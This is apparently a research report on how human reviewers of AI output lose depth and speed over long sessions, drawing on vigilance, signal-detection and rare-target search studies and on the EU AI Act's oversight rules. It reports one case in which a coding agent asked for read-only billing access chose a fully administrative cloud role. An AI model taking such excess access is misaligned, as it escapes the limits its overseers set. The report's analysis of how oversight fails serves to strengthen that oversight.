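# Reviewer fatigue, depth and speed in the human oversight of AI systems

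## What human reviewers of AI do, and what counts as a good review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce risk. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), overseers check outputs for accuracy, ask for explanations, overwrite what is wrong, and take manual control or stop the system when it malfunctions. Much of this work is repeated review, in which a person looks at something an AI system has made or proposes to do and accepts or rejects it.

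Reviewers may check AI output for hours at a time, often from systems that are nearly always right, and their checking tends to weaken as they go on. How much it weakens depends partly on how a good review is defined. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. That standard suits an organisation better than a single reviewer, because where most items contain no error, a careless approval usually does no harm, and a reviewer can be careless for a long time before anyone notices.

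### Four kinds of review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers to a question about how much paracetamol a child may take, and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. If the rater picks the smoother answer and overlooks its wrong dose, the mistake harms no child immediately, but it enters the training data. This risk is realistic, as the paper cites research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy.

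Another kind of review is approving the actions of an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps on its own, such as running commands or editing files, and may ask its user for permission along the way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company in which someone asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated classifier detected the mismatch. A human reviewer would have had to read the name of the role, know what it permits and compare that with the original instruction. Since August 2026 such a classifier has been the default reviewer for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

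Engineers usually review AI-written code after the agent has finished. At Adobe, one of the customers Anthropic describes, a team maintains pricing and promotional web pages for more than 90 countries. Its agents build and verify the pages, then engineers receive finished pull requests (proposed code changes). The engineers see the result of many steps that nobody watched. The code could contain a wrong discount rule for one country and still run without an error message.

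In the remaining kind of review, a person confirms a decision that an AI system has supported. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reviews those flags, interprets the images and decides what to do. An error can lead to a missed bleed, a delay or an unnecessary intervention. A senior radiologist may audit the decisions afterwards, while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy.

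These jobs give reviewers very different material. A radiologist can read the scan without the tool, while a person approving a command may have only a single line of text and a vague memory of what the agent was doing. Some reviewers are also much easier to evaluate than others because their errors are more likely to be discovered. A later scan may reveal a missed bleed, but nobody may ever recheck a rater's preference between two answers.

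### Depth and speed

Review depth is how thoroughly a reviewer examines the evidence that would reveal an error. It can be judged by what the reviewer checks and which errors they catch. A deep review of the head scan covers the regions the tool left unmarked as well as those it highlighted. Review speed is the time a reviewer takes per item, or the number of items reviewed per hour.

The time a reviewer spends on an item is not a reliable measure of depth. An experienced radiologist may see in twenty seconds what a trainee needs two minutes to find, and a distracted reviewer may leave an item open for ten minutes while answering email. Effort does not guarantee depth either, because a reviewer can work hard on the wrong evidence, for example by reading a coding agent's plan closely without ever opening the code. Mitchell and colleagues describe an earlier study of experienced developers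 overseeing such agents, in which some treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of single parts of a program).

Time still sets a limit on depth. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs awaiting review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Sixty outputs that each need twelve minutes add up to twelve hours of work. A reviewer with six hours can cover half of them properly, or all of them at half the time each, or something in between. In every case Naito expects the chance of catching an error to fall. He presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that points the same way: when promotion left examiners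 with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid.

L is hard to determine for generative AI. Someone checking a thermometer reading already knows that it is a temperature. Naito observes that a reviewer of a generated report must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion or the result of a calculation, because each needs a different check. Reviewers still have to do this when models become more accurate.

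The depth of a review is only partly up to the reviewer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer can change the outcome (causal power), can find out what is going on (epistemic access), can act on their own judgement (self-control) and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions). A conscientious reviewer whose screen doesn't show the relevant file lacks epistemic access, however long they look. Fatigue mostly threatens self-control and can leave the other conditions untouched, so an exhausted reviewer still has the formal power to reject.

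### Five things that people call fatigue

The word "fatigue" covers several problems with different causes. For example, a radiologist may wrongly confirm an AI tool's finding that a scan is clear when a small bleed is visible.

The radiologist may simply be tired. Tiredness comes from long hours or lack of sleep and eases with rest. It would impair their driving as well as their reading of scans.

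A radiologist who slept well and started work an hour ago can still miss an abnormal scan after seeing forty normal ones in a row. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals as time on task grows. Time on task is how long, or over how many items, a person has been reviewing without a break. The vigilance decrement is a measure of performance, so a reviewer can show it while feeling fully alert.

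Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without examining them after many similar requests, whether or not the person is tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The habit seems to depend more on the kind of request than on the person's general condition. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, although part of that gap must exist because most commands are harmless. A radiologist who clicks through a confirmation box on every scan could develop the same habit.

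Complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right. For example, after a year in which a tool never seemed to miss a bleed, a radiologist stops scrolling through the scans it clears. A colleague who joined last week and is new to the tool still scrolls through all of them.

In automation bias, the reviewer follows a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. Here the radiologist noticed a bright patch but dismissed it because the tool gave a low probability. This can happen on the first scan of the first day. The order of events may matter too. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related anchoring effect, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

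Several of these causes can affect the same person at once, and a missed bleed looks the same in the records whichever of them caused it. Telling them apart matters when trying to fix the problem, because a night's sleep helps a tired radiologist but doesn't give a complacent one any more reason to scroll through the scan.

### Hits, false alarms and the leaning towards approval

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes people who rely on a system too much and let faulty outputs through, and others who trust it too little, or themselves too much, and override correct ones. A measure of review quality has to count both kinds of mistake, since a reviewer who rejected everything would never let a faulty output through.

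Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s to study how observers detect faint signals in noise, describes a reviewer's performance with two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. In the standard model, the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every item. Suspicion of correct items follows a bell curve around a low average, and suspicion of faulty items follows a bell curve of the same width around a higher average. The reviewer rejects every item for which suspicion exceeds a cut-off.

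Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages. It measures how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, apart from any leaning towards approval. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. It measures how much evidence of a fault the reviewer wants before rejecting an item, so a positive c means a leaning towards approval.

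A reviewer might start a session with 80% hits and 10% false alarms. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and c is −½ (0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.2. By the end of the session, the reviewer might have 60% hits and 4% false alarms. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(4%) is −1.75, d′ is then about 2.0 and c is about 0.75. The reviewer tells good items from bad almost as well as before, but is much more willing to approve them.

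Suppose 50 of 1,000 items contain an error. The table compares this reviewer with two others who reach the same hit rate in different ways.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors missed (of 50) | Sound items rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 10 | 95 |
| Later, readier to approve | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.75 | 20 | 38 |
| Later, less able to tell good from bad | 60% | 22% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 20 | 209 |
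| Later, approving every fourth item unseen | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 | 0.59 | 20 | 71 |

All three later reviewers miss twice as many errors as at the start, so the hit rate alone cannot distinguish them. Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, would mislead a manager assessing the reviewer in the worked example. It rises from 89.5% to 94.2% even though the reviewer misses 10 more errors, because the reviewer also raises 57 fewer false alarms.

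Whether a higher criterion is a fault depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one missed error is as bad as k false alarms, the cut-off that minimises expected harm in this model is c = ln(19/k) ÷ d′, where 19 is the number of sound items for every faulty one. The starting reviewer's cut-off would be best if a missed error were about twelve times as bad as a false alarm, and the later reviewer's if it were about four times as bad. Both figures look far too low for a missed haemorrhage, though the later reviewer may have the better policy for typing errors in an internal memo.

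The reviewer in the bottom row of the table examines three items out of four exactly as well as at the start and approves the rest without examining them, yet the formulas give a lower sensitivity (d′) and a shifted criterion (c). So d′ and c describe a pattern of decisions, and finding its cause takes other evidence, such as a record of which items the reviewer opened. Calculating d′ and c also requires knowing which items were faulty. With only 50 faulty items, an observed hit rate of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. For a reviewer who approves everything, d′ is undefined because z(0%) is infinite.

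### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

In European Union law, *Article 14* (the European Commission's online text, as amended to 27 July 2026) requires providers, the firms that supply AI systems, to build those classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. That wording is broad enough to also cover complacency. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas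 such as law enforcement and border control.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of singling it out. One difficulty is that the provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides how many cases a reviewer handles in a day. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per item or a share of errors that an overseer has to catch. Naito points out that Article 14 presupposes reviewers with enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve.

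These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement under Annex III and medical devices under Annex I, so the later date would probably apply to the head-scan tool. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

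Deployers will also have to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for at least six months, where those logs are under their control. These records can help an investigator establish what the system did and, if they include approvals, who accepted its output and when. But a log of approvals shows only that someone clicked, not whether they examined the output. In the worked example, the reviewer's rejections fall from 135 per thousand items to 68. Someone with only the log could not tell whether the reviewer was catching fewer mistakes or the AI system was making fewer. To find out, an organisation needs items with known faults, which it can get by planting errors among the real items.

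## How detection falls during a long session

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published the first major laboratory experiments on it. *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test. A pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step about 12 times each half-hour, or once every 150 movements, and the participant had to report each skip.

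Participants who watched for two hours reported about 84% of the skips in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Most of the decline came within the first hour.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Waiting for a telephone call lowered another group's overall performance, but their detection rose sharply, without any rest, when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. Warning participants to expect more signals at a certain point made no difference. Mackworth also found that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research.

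However, half an hour is not a natural limit of attention. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies that used simple visual signals. When the signal did not move, detection fell only slightly, and almost all of the drop came within about 35 minutes. Detection fell more with moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He complained that many researchers averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when detection falls fastest.

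Detection declines much sooner in newer tasks. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) recommend a task in which most pictures stay on screen for 800 milliseconds and the participant looks for the few that stay for 1,120. Detection drops within three minutes. Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and over an hour are the same phenomenon, so an organisation cannot use either figure to decide how long its reviewers should work.

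### What makes the decrement larger

*The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) reports that the wartime decline in detection was greatest when signals were brief, faint, rare or simple. Later research concentrated instead on memory load and the event rate, which is the number of items per minute, whether or not they contain a signal.

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman had participants listen to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise and could judge each sound on its own. Others heard a tone every time and listened for a slightly louder one, so they had to compare each tone with their memory of the usual one. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but sensitivity fell only among people who compared tones from memory at the faster rate.

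See, Howe and colleagues checked this pattern in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, which *The vigilance decrement* summarises. Sensitivity declined in the vast majority of the 138 conditions tested. They measured each decline as the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods, divided by the leftover variation in scores, which excludes lasting differences between people. The average decline on this scale was 0.71, which is not the same as a fall of 0.71 in d′. The table gives the average for each kind of task, with the number of conditions in brackets.

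| What the observer had to do | Material | Slow event rate | Fast event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an item with everything needed in view | Physical features, such as brightness | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Judge an item with everything needed in view | Letters, digits or symbols | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Compare an item with a remembered standard | Physical features | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
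| Compare an item with a remembered standard | Letters, digits or symbols | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

In the row for physical features, sensitivity does show a large decline when a task combines memory load with speed, as Parasuraman predicted. But people also lost sensitivity in slow tasks that put no load on memory, where his account predicted no loss. See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity declines were much more common than researchers had believed. Some cells contain too little data to support much, especially those for letters and digits, which come closest to reading. Even those tasks could be as simple as recognising a blurred digit as a zero.

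### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

When two research teams first applied signal detection theory to this decline in 1963, they reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became less willing to report a signal but could still tell signals from non-signals just as well. Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that this ability, called sensitivity, fell. Their observers watched for occasional pauses in a moving clock hand, a task with a much higher rate of events than Broadbent and Gregory's.

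Most studies over the next decade supported Broadbent and Gregory. For example, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. Over the session, people's criterion became stricter, especially when large discs were rare, while their sensitivity stayed the same. John Swets reviewed the field in 1977 and wrote that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the fall in detections and often all of it. When sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

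A fall in sensitivity and a rise in criterion would both matter to someone checking AI output, but they would look different. The reviewer in the worked example starts with 80% hits and 10% false alarms. If their sensitivity fell by 20% and their criterion stayed the same, they would catch about 74% of errors and wrongly reject about 14% of sound items, and their manager might well notice the extra rejections. If their criterion rose instead, as it did in that example, they would miss more errors but also wrongly reject fewer sound items, so colleagues would probably find them easier to work with.

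Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* that much of the sensitivity loss the meta-analysis seemed to establish could be a statistical artefact. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. Suppose that an observer's hit rate falls from 84% to 74%, with no false alarms in either period. Since z(0%) is infinite, the analyst has to substitute some small false-alarm rate, and uses the same one for both periods. It cancels out in the comparison, so d′ appears to fall by 0.35. The whole decline is therefore counted as lost sensitivity, even if the observer has only become more cautious.

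The researchers tested the idea by asking people to respond whenever a word in a series named a four-legged animal. For one group, the other words all named everyday objects, while for another group they included lures, animals without four legs, which people are much more likely than objects to report by mistake. When the researchers analysed all the responses together, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, sensitivity held steady and the criterion still rose.

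Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the method, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the literature. The artefact cannot explain Parasuraman's result, for instance, because his participants rated their confidence in every judgement and made enough false alarms to measure. But it does weaken the meta-analysis, whose accuracy depended on the sensitivity scores in the original studies.

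In 1963, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested that detections can also fall because observers sometimes stop paying attention to the display. Observers report nothing during such a lapse, so both hits and false alarms drop, as they did for the reviewer in the earlier table who approved every fourth item unseen.

Researchers can distinguish lapses of attention from other causes of missed signals by varying the strength of the signal. An attentive observer with poor sensitivity misses faint signals but still catches obvious ones, while an observer whose mind is elsewhere misses both. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to data from a larger study, they no longer found evidence of lower sensitivity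 but did find evidence of lapses. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) studied a single kind of task and reached the conclusion stated in the title of their conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

The rise in the criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the decrement. Sensitivity probably falls in some fast tasks that require people to hold information in memory, but by less than the older average estimates.

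### Depletion, boredom and expectation

Resource theories hold that detection falls because watching for rare signals is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the brain can restore it. Underload theories hold that the task is monotonous and gives people too little to do, so they drift into their own thoughts or respond without thinking.

If watching drains a capacity, as the resource theories hold, a harder task should drain it faster, whereas if people are bored, a harder task should hold their attention better. The effects of event rate and memory load favour the resource theories. Other findings favour the boredom explanation. Gawron lists simple signals among the conditions that made the decrement worse, and Teichner notes that detection tends to decline less when people watch for several kinds of target or work in a noisier setting.

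The theories also differ on recovery, since someone who has run out of capacity needs rest, while someone who is bored needs a reason to pay attention. Mackworth's telephone message restored detection without a break, which is hard to explain by depletion. In 1958, H. M. Jenkins interrupted a monitoring task for 30 seconds every five minutes and greatly reduced the decline. Half a minute seems very short for restoring a depleted capacity, though frequent pauses might prevent the depletion.

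Resource theorists rely heavily on how people experience these tasks. Warm, Dember and Hancock, whom Gawron quotes, call underload "a myth" and describe vigilance tasks as demanding and frustrating. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because forcing oneself to keep watching something dull is also demanding and frustrating. In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise, the resource-control account, in which a person's total capacity stays the same during the session but their control over it weakens, so a growing share goes to daydreaming.

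Part of the decrement may come from changing expectations rather than depletion or boredom. Trainees often practise with many signals in a short time, then begin the real task expecting far too many. As they discover how rare signals are, they report fewer. In a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, Angus Craig found strong support for this adjustment as a major contributor to the rising criterion. Gawron reports that newly trained operators' performance declined less when their training had contained few signals. Human reviewers of AI systems who train on examples full of mistakes could show the same early decline without being tired.

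*The vigilance decrement* predicts that no single theory will explain the decline, because several causes can act together and their proportions can vary by task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes one plausible combination, in which falling motivation and effort lead people to adopt a stricter criterion while their perception stays intact. Someone managing reviewers has reason to schedule breaks under either kind of theory, since both can explain why breaks helped in Mackworth's experiment. The choice between theories matters more when deciding whether to make the work between breaks easier or more varied.

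### Experts at the end of a shift

Most of these participants were watching lights or clock hands that meant nothing to them. Professionals have more training and more at stake, and the evidence that their detection declines is more mixed.

In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010), 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 bone examinations, half of which contained one. Each participant read the set once before a day's clinical work and once after it. Accuracy, measured as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This area is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen fracture case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how suspicious a case must look before a reader reports a fracture,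 so the drop is good evidence that readers became slightly worse at telling fracture cases from normal ones. They also found it harder to focus their eyes at the end of the day.

Night work seems to have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Fatigue From Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns and Diagnostic Performance*, Hanna and colleagues (2018) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they looked for fractures, once when rested and once after a night shift. After the shift they were less accurate and took longer over each case, so a manager who judged depth by time spent would have rated the tired readings as more careful. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

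The largest study of experts found no vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts in England who examined the mammograms of more than a million women. As the experts worked through a batch, they became faster and more accurate, raising fewer false alarms with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. These results are compatible with the fracture studies, which compared people before and after a whole day or night of work. An expert may examine repetitive images for an hour or two without getting worse and still perform worse by the end of a shift.

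Evidence from outside radiology comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sanaka and colleagues (2009), in *Adenomas Are Detected More Often in Morning Than in Afternoon Colonoscopy*, analysed 3,619 procedures. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 29.3% of morning patients and 25.3% of afternoon patients. Patients were not randomly assigned to a time, so part of the gap may come from differences between the patients, such as how well they had prepared. But Gurudu and colleagues (2011) found no significant difference between morning and afternoon at a hospital where doctors worked only half-day blocks. This suggests that doctors' working hours contribute to the gap, although a comparison between hospitals cannot prove it.

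### The hungry judges

The best-known evidence that decisions deteriorate over a session comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose days included two breaks for food. Prisoners won about 65% of rulings at the start of each session. The share fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, so they prefer the easier option of leaving a prisoner where they are.

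The argument depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) found that the two were related. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Still, the cases heard last may also have been weaker in ways that nobody recorded.

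*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Andreas Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that the way judges plan their time could produce a steep decline in favourable rulings, even if cases arrived in random order. Favourable rulings took longer, about seven minutes against five. If a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can roughly foresee how a case will go, they will start one that is heading for a quick rejection and leave a likely release until after the meal. Rejections then fill the final places in each session, although the judge's standards haven't changed. Glöckner concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of mental depletion, but this doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

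Large tests have also found little support for ego depletion, the theory behind the judges' supposed exhaustion. It holds that every act of self-control draws on one limited store, so resisting a temptation or following a tedious rule leaves less for the next task. Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated a test by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. One group did a demanding letter-search task and the other an easy version, and then everyone did a second task that required self-control. The groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Another test, by Vohs and colleagues (2021), with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, found a difference of 0.06.

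These experiments involved only a few minutes of effort, so they cannot rule out an effect of six hours of hearings. But they do mean that ego depletion is not an established mechanism for such an effect. They don't refute the resource theory of vigilance, because its supporters say the resource is the specific capacities needed to control attention and memory, not a general store of willpower.

"Decision fatigue", the claim that making many decisions makes later ones worse, now rests mainly on patterns in workplace records. In *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics*, Linder and colleagues (2014) studied nearly 22,000 visits for respiratory infections and found that the odds of an antibiotic prescription were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. But Andersson and colleagues (2025) looked for similar changes in Swedish healthcare data and found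 no evidence of decision fatigue (*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*). Long working hours can clearly impair people, but the number of decisions they have made is a much less certain cause, and the parole study, if cited as evidence for it, is open to the objection about case order.

### From watching to reading

Checking a long AI output differs from watching Mackworth's clock in two ways that should help the reviewer. A wrong figure in a report stays on the page, whereas the clock hand's skipped step is gone after a second. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain visible. The reviewer also sets the pace. Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity at 30 sounds a minute. Reviewers don't read reports at that rate, though someone clicking through short permission requests could come closer to it.

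A reader who misses a wrong figure can catch it later, while it remains visible, only by looking at it again. Readers who notice that their attention has drifted can go back a paragraph, but those who don't notice will carry on to the end.

Participants in Mackworth's clock test knew exactly what a signal looked like, whereas someone reviewing a report has to watch for many kinds of error, such as an invented reference, a missing exception or a conclusion that doesn't follow. The reviewer may also need to remember page 2 to notice the mistake on page 30. Shalev points out that spotting a spelling mistake in one sentence is easy and reviewing a long text is harder. Displaying the source beside the output would leave reviewers with less to remember, but the meta-analysis gives only modest grounds for expecting this to prevent a decline. In fast tasks with letters and digits, the average loss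 was 0.47 when everything was in view and 0.76 when people compared from memory, but the second figure comes from only five conditions.

The rising criterion seems more likely to carry over, because it concerns how reviewers decide rather than how well they see. A reviewer who has read 20 sound reports may let an odd sentence pass in the next one, though they would have checked the same sentence against the source in the first report. In Mackworth's experiment, the observer had to act to report a signal, and doing nothing counted as a miss. Rejecting an AI output usually takes more effort than approving it, since the reviewer has to explain what is wrong and perhaps wait for a new version. That extra effort would also push a tired reviewer toward approving.

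## Why reviewers miss the rare errors of a reliable system

A rested reviewer can approve a faulty item even at the start of a session. People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They may also check a system less because it has usually been right (complacency), or follow its answer despite contrary evidence (automation bias). As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer and reviewers trust it more, so they can catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

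### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in a jumble of overlapping, see-through photographs, similar to an X-ray of a suitcase. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms were very rare, at about 0.03%.

A target's prevalence is the share of pictures that contain it. In review, the equivalent is the error base rate, the share of reviewed items that contain an error. People missed targets even though the pictures stayed on screen until they answered.

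How often people miss one kind of target seems to depend on how rare that kind is, even when other targets are common. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed common and rare targets in one session, people missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a less common kind and 52% of the rarest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an AI system often invents references and very occasionally recommends a dangerous dose, a reviewer who has become good at catching the invented references could still be poor at noticing the dangerous dose.

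### Searching less and wanting more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert explain the effect with two thresholds. The quitting threshold is how long someone searches before deciding nothing is there. The identification threshold is another name for the criterion. When targets become rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before reporting one. Someone reviewing a long AI report might skim the last ten pages, and might notice a doubtful sentence on page 3 but let it go.

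The evidence for early stopping comes from response times and eye movements. People answer faster just before a miss than just before a hit, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites research in which many misses occurred because the observer never looked at the target.

The evidence for a stricter criterion is stronger. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches with rare targets and searches in which about half the displays contained a target. People's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity hardly differed. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals favoured striking results, so the true average could be lower.

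People may miss rare targets partly because they stop too soon, but a 2007 experiment gives little reason to expect that making reviewers spend at least two minutes on each item would help them catch more. Wolfe and a larger team tried slowing people down, along with several other remedies, such as having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of their seven manipulations improved detection. It interrupted long runs in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People also raised more false alarms afterwards, as they would if the bursts had made them more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other objects.

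Some misses happen because people press the wrong button. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without the key missed 10% of targets when half the displays contained one and 31% when one in fifty did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had often seen the target but had already pressed the usual "absent" button. This explanation suits fast, easy tasks like this one, in which participants took less than three seconds per display on average. The effect was harder to eliminate when Wolfe's team used more difficult pictures that looked more like real luggage X-rays. Reviewers who click "approve" every few seconds could make the same mistake, but someone who has spent ten minutes on a report probably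 wouldn't.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, based on 60 participants. When targets are rare, people's minds wander more often, and they miss targets as a result. Some researchers find similar lapses of attention in long monitoring tasks, but in this account the rarity of targets causes them. Mind wandering and a stricter criterion can occur in the same session.

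Feedback also changes the size of the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted more when they learned after every picture whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people how rare targets are. Reviewers of AI output seldom hear whether an approval was correct, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect on them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people have done the opposite, widening a category to include borderline cases as clear examples became rarer. A reviewer who finds few real errors might similarly start rejecting reports for awkward phrasing. However, search tasks without feedback haven't reliably shown this widening.

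### Professionals and rare cancers

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect of rarity in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, were added to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

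False positives, by contrast, were less common in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory. The formulas introduced earlier give a criterion (c) of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists required more evidence of cancer in the clinic. Sensitivity (d′) was also lower in the clinic, about 1.4 compared with 1.8, but with only 50 cancers, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

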